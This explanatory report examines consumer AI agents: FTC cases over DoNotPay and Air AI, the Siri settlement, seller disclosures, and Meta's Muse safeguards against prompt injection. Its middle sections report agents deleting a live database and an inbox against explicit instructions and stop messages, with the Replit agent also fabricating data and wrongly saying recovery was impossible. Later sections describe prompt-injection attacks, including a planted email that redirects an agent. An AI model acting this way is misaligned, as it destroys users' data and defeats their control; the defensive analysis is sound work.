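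DoNotPay had connected its software to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but none of its technology had been trained on a full and current collection of US law. Its employees had not tested most of the legal documents for accuracy, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. DoNotPay also advertised a tool for small businesses that would check a website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the tool could not do this.

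The company's website also attributed praise for the robot lawyer to the *Los Angeles Times*. The praise came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the phrase was still in its app-store listings in November 2023.

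The FTC charged under Section 5 that some of DoNotPay's claims were false, including claims about the website check and several advertised features that subscribers could not use. It also charged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false or unsubstantiated. For this second charge, the FTC needed to show only that the company had no good evidence that its letters matched a lawyer's, not that they were worse.

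The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, equal to about 5,400 of its two-month subscription payments, and to email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, it may not claim that a product performs like a lawyer or another professional unless it has objective tests or similar evidence, evaluated by qualified people. For five years after an ad last runs, it must also keep any test results that contradict the ad.

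The order's list of professional services includes bookkeeping and payroll, work for which some sellers now offer agents. The order binds only DoNotPay, but the general requirement to substantiate claims applies to all sellers. Andrew Ferguson, one of the commissioners who voted for the case, wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as any other industry, and that Congress had not given it power to regulate AI as such. The FTC can therefore stop a seller from exaggerating what an agent does, but on this view it has no general power to decide how safe an agent must be before it goes on sale.

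### Air AI's replacement for staff

Air AI charged far more than a consumer subscription of $20 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), it took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses in a few years. An "access card" for coaching and software cost $15,000 to $30,000, apparently depending on how much the customer could pay. A licence to use and resell the company's calling program cost $25,000 to $100,000.

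The company said its calling program could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, sound like a real person and act in more than 5,000 apps. It also said the program could do a salesperson's whole job without training or supervision. In a marketing video, it promised that the program "never fails to deliver consistent performance". That is a very strong claim about reliability, since none of the agents in the Princeton study came close to perfect consistency.

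Some customers never received the calling program. Those who did often found it couldn't place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. They had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months building a test version for a construction company, but it read out confidential parts of the script, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers when the script had none. He concluded he couldn't show it to the company.

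The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 under Section 5 and two other rules. The Telemarketing Sales Rule bans deception in selling by phone, and the Business Opportunity Rule requires evidence for claims about how much a buyer will earn. Much of the case concerned Air AI's promises about money rather than its software. The company had told people they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, and it rarely paid the refunds it had promised. The two rules would pose less risk to a company that sells a $20 subscription online and makes no promises about income.

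A refund guarantee is a contractual guardrail that works only if the seller can pay. In August 2024, one of Air AI's owners told customers by email that the owners had spent all their money and could not refund them yet, but the company continued to sell licences.

The FTC and Air AI later agreed to settle, and on 24 March 2026 the FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026) asked the court to approve the settlement. The order would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment. The FTC agreed to suspend most of the judgment because the defendants could not pay, leaving $50,000 for customers, or about 26 cents for every $100 they lost. The order takes effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late May 2026.

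### Siri features that had not shipped

Apple's case concerned an agent that did not yet exist as a product. In June 2024 the company showed a version of Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's messages and email, and take actions in apps. In one example, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) reports that Apple promoted these features in several places, including its website and a television commercial.

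The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 without the Siri features that Apple advertised for it. In March 2025, Apple delayed the features and withdrew the ads, which had been running for several months. Buyers had a working phone but not the advertised assistant. The blogger Michael Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, put the phone's price at "$800+". Apple presented the assistant in June 2026 and planned to release it that September, two years after the phones.

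The first lawsuit, filed in March 2025 in San Jose, California, accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition, as Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported. It sought class action status, which lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*.

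The buyers argued that they had paid more for their phones because of the promise of a better Siri, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). Under this price premium theory, a buyer can recover the part of the price that reflected the missing features, even if the rest of the phone worked.

MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) reported the settlement on 5 May 2026, and a judge preliminarily approved it in July. Apple denies wrongdoing, and no court has found it liable, as the buyers' lawyers acknowledge in Clarkson Law Firm's *Apple Intelligence False Advertising*. They told the court that continuing the case would be risky, partly because Apple had advertised through so many channels and because of when it eventually released the features.

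US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 can claim $25 per device, rising to as much as $95 if few people claim. The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). In November, GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026) put the likely payment at $61 (just under 8% of the price of an $800 phone) or more. The judge will consider final approval in February 2027, according to Sina's *苹果Siri AI集体诉讼和解案“最终批准听证会”定于明年2月* (2026), so someone who bought an iPhone 16 at launch will wait more than two years for the money.

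These cases were relatively easy to bring because nobody had to measure a success rate. DoNotPay had not tested its AI lawyer, Air AI's program often could not make a call, and the features Apple advertised were not on the phones. A case over an agent that completes nine errands out of ten would be harder, because a dissatisfied customer would have to show that the ad promised more than that and would need failure records that only the seller has.

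### Agent washing

Agent washing is selling a chatbot or simple automation as an autonomous agent. The usual estimate of how common it is comes from Gartner, a technology consultancy, which said in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents really did. That is 6.5% if "thousands" means 2,000 and 2.6% if it means 5,000.

Gartner did not list the 130 companies in its announcement or explain how it had counted them. It described a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organisations were investing in agents, not what the products could do. Gartner also earns money by helping companies choose suppliers, so it benefits when they are unsure whom to trust. The figure of 130 is probably best read as an informed guess about business software in mid-2025, and a consumer can't use it to judge whether a particular $20 agent is genuine.

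A buyer can learn more by checking what the product does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a product as an agent. It must do most of a task without continuous input from the user. It must be able to pursue a general goal, which in practice means using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation and adapt to different kinds of task.

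DoNotPay's letter-writing feature, which put a phrase into a standard letter, would fail this test. The agent that moved the dentist's appointment would pass, and Muse, dots, Duet and Google's Tasks can all do similar work. Agent washing is therefore less of a concern with these products than the chance that they work less well than their sellers suggest.

### What sellers had published by the end of 2025

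The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of what sellers disclose about their agents. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, then checked the list against other catalogues and with two experts on Chinese products. Besides meeting the four conditions, a product had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks. It also needed a large audience or an important developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. Thirty products qualified as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications such as ChatGPT agent, five mainly operated browsers or computers, and 13 automated work in companies.

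For each product, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information, including the price, the underlying model, approval requests, emergency stops and outside testing. They used only public material and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 17% of all entries, and for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) related to safety. Sellers told the public much more about what an agent does than about how they had checked it. A company with an empty entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private, but unpublished results are of little use to a buyer deciding which agent to trust.

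Only four of the 30 products, including ChatGPT agent, had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Many developers publish a system card, a document describing tests of a language model, but the same model can behave differently in another harness. Testing whether a model refuses to help with fraud doesn't show whether the agent asks before it spends money, or whether it can still reach an account after the user disconnects it. When the index came out in February 2026, the University of Cambridge said that 23 of the 30 products had no published results from outside testing.

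The agents launched in autumn 2026 came too late for the index. Meta published a separate document, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, on the day it introduced the agent. It is less clear whether dots and Duet have their own safety documents, apart from those OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models. Google's detailed help page for its agent gives instructions and warnings but does not report test results.

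A seller's document can also describe a safeguard without showing how well it works. If Meta says that Muse asks before it buys something, a customer learns what should happen, but not how often Muse fails to ask. To measure that, someone would have to count purchases with and without an approval request, preferably over thousands of tasks.

### Launch claims and the sellers' own warnings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned about the risks of ChatGPT agent when the company launched it in July 2025. He said he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or give it much personal information. He advised people to give the agent only the access a task required. He said it was riskier to ask it to deal with all of last night's email without any follow-up questions, because a malicious message might trick it into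 revealing private data.

Fourteen months later, sellers were advertising agents that work in the background and have continuing access to email. OpenAI said dots were "built to handle everything", but they stumbled during the launch demonstration. This shows that dots couldn't handle everything when OpenAI made the claim, but one failed demonstration is weak evidence of how often a product fails, just as Google's story of a successful call to a garage was weak evidence that its product works.

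A regulator would probably not read the claim literally, because few customers expect software to handle everything and the FTC says it challenges only reasonable interpretations of an ad. A narrower claim is easier to test and so puts more of a burden on the seller. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the company's agent gets better results with less effort and gives "selling a car for more" as an example. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that Muse tends to get a higher price than the owner would. The table lists suggested evidence for some of the sellers' claims.

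| Agent | Claim or advertised use | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Sells a car for more | Sale prices of similar cars, some sold with Muse and some without |
| Muse | Lowers a bill | The share of attempts that produced a saving, and the average saving after any fees or lost services |
| Muse | Has protections "that no other agent provides" | A dated comparison with competing agents |
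| Dots | "Built to handle everything" | Too broad to test, but OpenAI could report results for the tasks it shows to customers |
| Claude Duet | Prepares payroll and finds unpaid invoices | The number of wrong or missing entries in the accounts of real businesses |

Claims about competitors can also become outdated quickly. Meta says a dedicated virtual machine is one of the protections that set Muse apart, but by December 2026 Google was also giving each account an isolated virtual machine. Meta would need to recheck at least that part of its claim.

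Meta's launch announcement describes many safeguards. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, keeps a record of its actions, and lets users decide which apps it can reach. Some purchases also come with protection through the payment service Link, including cover for damaged or lost items. But the announcement doesn't warn that Muse may misunderstand a request or do a task badly. It says anyone can use the agent immediately, with "no learning curve". A first-time user could easily conclude that the work doesn't need checking.

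Anthropic is more specific about Duet, which it says can misjudge urgency or misread context. If Duet treats an overdue invoice as routine, for example, a small-business owner may lose money without seeing any error message. An owner who knows about this weakness can check the items Duet has marked as unimportant. But the warning doesn't include an error rate, so it doesn't help the owner decide how often to check.

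### Warnings and gradual release as disclosure

Sellers can reply that they do tell customers about the risks, as Google does on its help page and Altman did on the day ChatGPT agent launched. Companies also release agents in stages, as OpenAI did with Operator and Anthropic did with Duet. This gives them time to find problems before more people depend on the product. Altman argued in 2025 that some risks would become clear only through real use and that people should adopt agents slowly.

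No laboratory test covers every website, mailbox and misunderstanding an agent will encounter, so a seller that waited for complete evidence would never release anything. A waiting list also limits how many people can lose money to an unforeseen error. A plain warning such as "don't use this for high-stakes tasks" may help an ordinary user more than a long technical report.

A warning that an agent can make mistakes applies equally to one that fails once in ten tasks and one that fails once in 10,000, though the two need very different amounts of supervision. Gradual release lets the seller learn how often an agent fails, but customers usually don't get that information. When OpenAI moved dots from the $100 plan to the $20 plan, new subscribers could infer that the company was satisfied with the early results, but they could not see how many purchases had gone wrong.

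Where the warning appears also matters. US advertising law considers the overall impression an ad makes, so a sentence on a help page may not correct a misleading headline. People tend to see the launch video first, and many will never open the help page. Altman's warning was better placed because he gave it as part of the launch.

Sellers could add a few numbers to their warnings without revealing how their models work. For each kind of task, they could publish how many the agent attempted, how many it finished, and how many led to a wrong payment or an unwanted deletion or message. They might reasonably object that these figures would make companies look worse for having customers who try harder tasks, or for counting failures honestly. Sellers would first have to agree on what counts as a finished task, including whether to give partial credit.

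## Two deletions that instructions did not prevent

Without figures from sellers, the public learns about unwanted deletions largely from users who describe their own accidents. Two users who gave detailed accounts had both told the agent not to change anything without their approval. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a business's live database. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

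### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. On 12 July 2025 he blogged about using Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He was building a web app for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, notes that the app and the database were both inside Replit. The agent could change either.

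In the first eight days, Lemkin complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, Tom's Hardware reported, although he still liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and told the agent to show him every proposed change first. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes his post of 18 July, in which he said Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes" and had now deleted the production (live) database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

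Lemkin discovered the deletion too late to stop it. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025). This apparent confession is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces a plausible reply to whatever question it receives, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation.

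Lemkin also said that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. But he had complained about fabricated data before the deletion, so at least some of it can't have been part of a cover-up.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. The Alicante post also says the data was recovered, but credits Replit. A customer who believed the agent might have started again from nothing, so after an accident it is safer to check the seller's documentation for recovery options than to ask the agent.

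Nolan (2025) reported on 23 July, in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that Replit's chief executive had responded to the accident. According to Geeks Around Globe, the chief executive apologised and the company introduced fixes, including separate databases for development and live use and a safer rollback.

### Summer Yue's inbox

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and had tried it for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. She then gave it access to her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you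 to".

The agent reached Yue's mail by running commands on the Mac mini, which let it delete messages as well as search them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Its commands carried comments such as "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

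The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's list of AI incidents. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. So Yue could probably have restored many of them, but it is unclear whether she did.

When Yue asked about her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It then wrote the rule into its memory file. Yue called the episode a "Rookie mistake tbh", Windows Central reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

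OpenClaw had a stop control at the time. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue the harness recognises a message consisting only of the word "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone, so the harness apparently treated them as ordinary conversation, which the model could misread or answer too late.

OpenClaw (2026) responded within days with version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the messages that end a run. Yue's order at 6:01 would now work, but her order at 6:02 probably still wouldn't, because the whole message has to match a listed phrase. Under a looser rule, a task such as "stop the newsletter from reaching my inbox" could end the run.

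### Whether the agent lost the instruction

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent, that text is the whole record of the task, including every email it has opened. When the record approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by having a model summarise the older part. From then on, the model that chooses the next action receives the summary and the most recent messages instead of the full record.

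OpenClaw's *Compaction* states that the full history stays on the user's disk, but the model no longer receives all of it. If the summary reads "the user wants help clearing old email" and omits "wait for approval", the model has the goal without its main condition.

This also explains how a test on a small inbox could have been misleading. Text is measured in tokens, chunks of roughly four characters on average in English. Under OpenClaw's rules in November 2026, a model with a window of a million tokens starts compaction at 750,000 tokens, or 1,500 emails at an assumed 500 tokens each. An inbox of 50 messages would never reach that threshold, no matter how long the test ran.

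The evidence that this happened to Yue is incomplete. OpenClaw's documentation for the version current in mid-February 2026 lists automatic compaction as on by default, which fits her account. But CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that nobody has published the session's logs or a technical report from the maker. The summary may have left out the instruction or made it vaguer, or the instruction may have survived and the model acted against it.

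The agent's statement that it remembered the instruction seems to favour the last possibility, but it isn't strong evidence because it came after the deletions and Yue's question may have reintroduced the rule. Loss through compaction is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is mainly Yue's own account.

OpenClaw has since made such a loss less likely. By November 2026, its harness carried a copy of the user's active request from one summary to the next. It also reserved a quarter of the text that the summarising model reads for the user's older messages. Without such a reserve, an instruction as short as Yue's, which was about 100 characters long, competes for space with 160,000 characters of email and command results. OpenClaw says older details and pending requests can still drop out when a summary fails its quality checks and the required facts don't fit, but the user now sees a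 warning when this happens. In July, OpenClaw described ordinary compaction as silent by default.

Compaction may have had nothing to do with the Replit accident. Lemkin complained that the agent repeatedly ignored freezes, including ones he had just reminded it of. But in both accidents, the user's rule existed only as text in the conversation.

### Instructions and permissions

Each action a model takes depends on everything in its context window, not just the instruction, so the risk of a forbidden action adds up over a long job. An agent that goes through 10,000 emails in batches of 20 has 500 opportunities to break a rule. If the batches are independent, a model that follows the rule in 99.9% of them would still break it at least once in 39% of such jobs.

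The harness stores permissions outside the conversation, so summarising the conversation does not change them. OpenClaw's security documentation makes the same distinction. It describes guardrails written into the model's instructions as "soft guidance only" and relies on tool restrictions, approval settings and isolation for enforcement.

The new rule in the memory file of Yue's agent is still an instruction. Storing it there protects it from compaction, so it should help if the agent did lose the original. But it would not stop a model that had read the rule and proposed a deletion anyway.

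Permissions can also fail, typically because they cover less than the user thinks. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that a read-only session removes the tools for editing files and refuses shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. But a user who blocks only the "write" tool leaves the agent free to make changes through shell commands. Blocking "write" would not have stopped Yue's agent, which deleted her mail with shell commands.

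A user can solve this problem with a list of permitted commands or a read-only login for the agent. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how a list entry can cover a program only when its arguments match a pattern, so a user could permit the mail program's search function but not its delete function. An entry for the whole program would permit both. With a login that only allows the agent to read the mailbox, Google's servers would reject a deletion even if the harness allowed the command. The read-only login is more reliable because it doesn't depend on software running on the user's own computer.

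### Guardrails that would have limited the damage

The table applies five guardrails, other than approval requests, to the two accidents.

| Guardrail | Lemkin's database | Yue's inbox | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access by default | Prevents the deletion during the freeze | Prevents the deletion and still allows suggestions | Granting more access for each job that changes something, or doing the last step by hand |
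| Separate test and live data | Confines the deletion to a copy | Helps little, because the job required the real inbox | Time to set up the copy and keep it realistic; an extra step to put changes live |
| Delayed deletion | Leaves time to restore the data | Leaves time to restore the mail, as Gmail's trash does | Storage space; sensitive data remains for longer |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Restore the data even if the agent deletes the project's own copies | Restore the mail even if the agent empties the trash | Storage and upkeep; changes since the last backup are lost |
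| Stop control that works from a phone | No effect, because he noticed too late | Saves the mail the agent has not yet deleted | Occasional accidental stops and half-finished jobs |

Read-only access would have limited both users very little. Yue had asked for suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to delete anything, and she could have granted more access after reading the list. Nobody needs to change anything during a freeze. Read-only access would be much more limiting for someone who wants an agent to file incoming mail all day, because filing requires making changes. That user could let the agent move messages between folders but not delete them.

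Separate test data is more useful for software than for email. A developer can run an agent on a copy of a database, so that any damage is confined to the copy, and check the result before putting it live. Yue had a test inbox but still lost mail from her real one, partly because the test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. A copy of her full inbox would have been a better test, but it would have exposed as much private information to the agent as the real one did.

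Delayed deletion, such as a trash folder, lets users undo ordinary mistaken deletions with almost no effort. It fails if the agent can also empty the trash, so an important mailbox needs a copy behind a different login. Replit's rollback saved Lemkin's data, but a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the customer's own edits. With one backup a day, a user can lose up to a day's work.

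A stop control only helps if someone is watching. If an agent deletes 100 messages a minute, stopping it at 6:01 instead of 6:04 saves 300 messages but doesn't restore those already deleted. An agent that works overnight could finish the job before its user wakes up. Stopping also leaves any completed summary in place, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, so a user who resumes the same conversation may be continuing without the original instruction. Starting a new conversation and restating the limit is safer.

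For a person with one mailbox and no technical help, read-only access and a trash folder that the agent can't empty are probably the best safeguards to start with, ahead of a virtual machine, which would not have saved Yue's mail. They don't require anyone to notice the mistake while it is happening.

### A paid service and free software

Lemkin, a customer who had spent over $600 in a few days, blamed Replit. He asked publicly how anyone could use it for live systems if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit ran the agent and hosted the app and the data, so it could change all of them. Its chief executive's apology did not settle whether the company owed Lemkin anything for lost time. But Lemkin could complain to a single company, and it risked losing paying customers.

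Yue blamed herself, and it is less clear who else she could have blamed. Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, as Willison wrote in January 2026, and it is open source, so anyone may inspect and change its code. Nobody sells the agent, so there is no purchase price to refund, and free software usually comes without a warranty. The company that supplies the language model doesn't control the harness that runs the commands.

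OpenClaw's documentation treats the user as a "trusted operator" and assigns them much of the responsibility. It describes the software as "both a product and an experiment" and advises people to start with the smallest access that works. By May 2026, the agent ran commands on the user's computer without asking unless the user tightened the settings. OpenClaw called this default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience. It is unclear whether the same default applied in February.

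By November, OpenClaw's *Security* told users that the software "ships with conservative defaults". Its examples concern who can message the agent and reach it over a network. Those defaults protect against strangers, so they wouldn't have helped Yue, whose agent was working on a task she had given it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these choices to the user. People who install OpenClaw often want an agent that works without interruption, and they can read the code and change any setting. The developers also published a free fix for the stop phrases within days. Several commenters thought that Yue in particular should have known that a rule in the chat might not last.

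But Yue works on AI safety for a living and still relied on an instruction in the chat. Many first-time users will do the same, and most people keep a program's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults decides how much protection those users get, even if the software is free. A company that hosts an agent can correct a bad default for every customer at once. OpenClaw's developers can publish a correction, but each user has to install it.

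### Three accidents and an unknown rate

A few days after Lemkin's accident, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that people control by typing commands, deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta while he was trying it out, according to Vanlightly. Three such cases show that agents delete things their users wanted to keep, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which an agent could have done the same and didn't. Three accidents in 10,000 sessions would be far too many for an agent with access to a person's only copy of something, but most people would accept three in 100 million.

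These cases also became known for reasons unrelated to how common such accidents are. Lemkin was already writing about his project for an audience of company founders, and Yue's job made her accident a better news story than an accountant's would have been. Many users who lose a few files probably tell nobody, and some may never notice, so the true number of accidents is likely to be higher than the published number. The number of sessions without an accident is also unknown, and incident lists such as the OECD's don't record it.

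All three accidents predate the models that run the main consumer agents as of December 2026. In the Princeton tests, newer models broke fewer rules, so they may also be better at obeying an instruction to wait. But those tests did not examine whether a rule survives compaction, which depends on the harness as well as the model. A seller could measure this by giving its agent a test mailbox large enough to force a compaction, telling it at the start not to delete anything, and counting the runs in which it deletes something.

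## How Meta's Muse is contained, and what testers found

According to Arab News, Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's email. But Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta sets many of the limits that OpenClaw leaves to its users. Meta described these limits in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) on 8 September 2026, the day it launched the agent. Its staff had given Muse access to their own inboxes and calendars since early 2026, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned". He writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and tried to limit what it could do then.

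### Why training does not solve prompt injection

The harness can label a stranger's email as untrusted, but the model treats the label as more text and may still follow an instruction in the email. A conventional mail program would just display the words "forward all messages", because its commands come from buttons and menus, not the body of an email.

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) calls prompt injection "an open challenge" that the company expected to work on for years. It compares the problem to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

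OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacking model drafted a malicious text, received a simulation of the agent's response, and revised the text several times before finalizing it. It found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

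OpenAI has an advantage in this search because it can read the agent's reasoning and outsiders can't. But an attacker needs only one weakness that OpenAI has missed, and can send the same email to a million people at little cost. If the agents ignored the email's instruction in 99.9% of those mailboxes, they would still follow it in 1,000. Attackers also adjust their texts until one works, so testing an agent against a fixed set of old attacks probably makes it look safer than it is.

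Meta has since also acknowledged, in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, that Muse Spark, like many competing models, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent. Meta wrote this when it released the model for its Meta AI chatbot, and the version that runs Muse may be more resistant, because Meta says it trained that version to be aware of such attacks. Willison reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had begun offering a more restrictive setting, called Lockdown Mode, to personal accounts, including free ones.

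### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't make a model immune to prompt injection can still take away something the attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published ten months before Muse launched, lists three properties of an agent:

- it processes text from sources the user has no reason to trust;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or send information out.

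Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session under the rule. A new session starts with an empty context window. Meta took the idea from a similarly named rule for developers of the Chromium browser and from what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads its user's mail and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack needs all three properties, so a developer can stop it by removing any one of them, though each removal makes the assistant less useful.

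| Properties Email-Bot keeps | Restriction | Why the attack fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data and outside actions | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The malicious email never reaches the model | Help with mail from new customers, shops and other strangers |
| Untrusted text and outside actions | It has no access to the real mailbox | There is nothing private to steal | Most of the point of an email assistant |
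| Untrusted text and private data | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The private messages can't leave | Time spent checking drafts |

Moving the dentist's appointment requires all three properties. The agent could look up the practice's opening hours in a separate session that has no access to the calendar. But to book the new time, it still has to combine information from a stranger's web page with the user's free mornings, and be able to click "Confirm". Most errands people would give a personal agent are like this, so a developer who applied the rule strictly could sell an agent that handles only a few of them.

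Meta's rule allows an agent that needs all three properties, provided it does not work autonomously and a person or "another reliable means of validation" checks what it does. Meta conceded in 2025 that this requirement is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where involving a person can be "disruptive or ineffective". It planned research on oversight agents that would do some of the checking. Muse works in the background and has a component of this type, called Sentinel. Whether Muse satisfies Meta's rule therefore depends largely on how reliable Sentinel is.

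The rule also doesn't protect users from an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. If Yue's agent had read only mail from her friends, it would have had just two of the properties but could still have deleted her inbox.

### Two areas in one virtual machine

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine with a browser, the user's files, and the data and login details for connected services. Sheasha describes it as two isolated areas on one computer. The working area contains the harness, the user's workspace and every tool the agent runs. The safety services run outside it. Meta expects untrusted text to reach the working area, so it built the rest of the machine to withstand an attacker who has taken over that area.

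The operating system, Linux, enforces the separation. The working area has its own file system, separate from the one that holds more sensitive data, and Linux blocks some requests from programs running there. A program with full administrator rights inside the area has only an ordinary user's rights outside it, so it lacks permission to change the safety services.

This separation matters because Muse can build its own tools and edit its own software. An agent with that much freedom can often change the settings that are supposed to limit it. Muse can rewrite much of its working area but shouldn't be able to alter the software that checks its actions.

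One of the safety services is a set of models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. They look for signs of prompt injection and other threats in what the harness sends to the main model and in what comes back.

Another service stores the user's passwords and access tokens, which let a connector into an account. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, Muse can use these without seeing them because the model works with stand-ins, and the real credentials replace them only when a request leaves for the network. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal a password gets only the stand-in. Meta says the protection also covers passwords that users type into the browser themselves, and payments use one-time card numbers for a similar reason.

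Hiding a password from an agent doesn't protect the account from misuse, because an agent signed in to a mailbox can read and send mail without knowing the password.

Sentinel runs as a separate process that the agent can't override, and nothing Muse does is supposed to reach the internet without its approval. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the policies in force, then allows it, blocks it or, if no policy authorises it, asks the user.

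### One malicious email

Suppose a user asks Muse to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward last year's tax return to an outside address. The classifiers are the first safeguard that could catch the instruction, when the harness sends the message to the main model. They are most likely to detect attacks that resemble earlier ones.

If they miss it, the main model may still treat the instruction as part of the email and carry on with the summary. If the model follows the instruction, it will look for the tax return. The walls around the working area won't prevent this, because the user has allowed Muse to read the mailbox. They are meant to stop other kinds of instructions, such as one to switch off the classifiers or change Sentinel's policies.

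The attacker then needs Muse to send the document out. Meta lets users restrict Muse to reading mail, which would prevent it from forwarding the message. But Muse also has a browser, so an attacker could try to make it upload the document to a website. Hiding credentials doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wants the document rather than a password.

Sentinel checks both routes. If no policy allows Muse to send documents to that address or website, Sentinel prompts the user for approval. The user requested a summary, so they have good reason to refuse. This check fails if the user approves the request without reading it, or if an earlier policy is too broad. For example, a standing permission to email anyone might let Muse send the tax return without prompting the user.

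If every check fails, the virtual machine should still limit the damage to one user. The attacker would have that person's tax return but would not be able to get into anyone else's machine.

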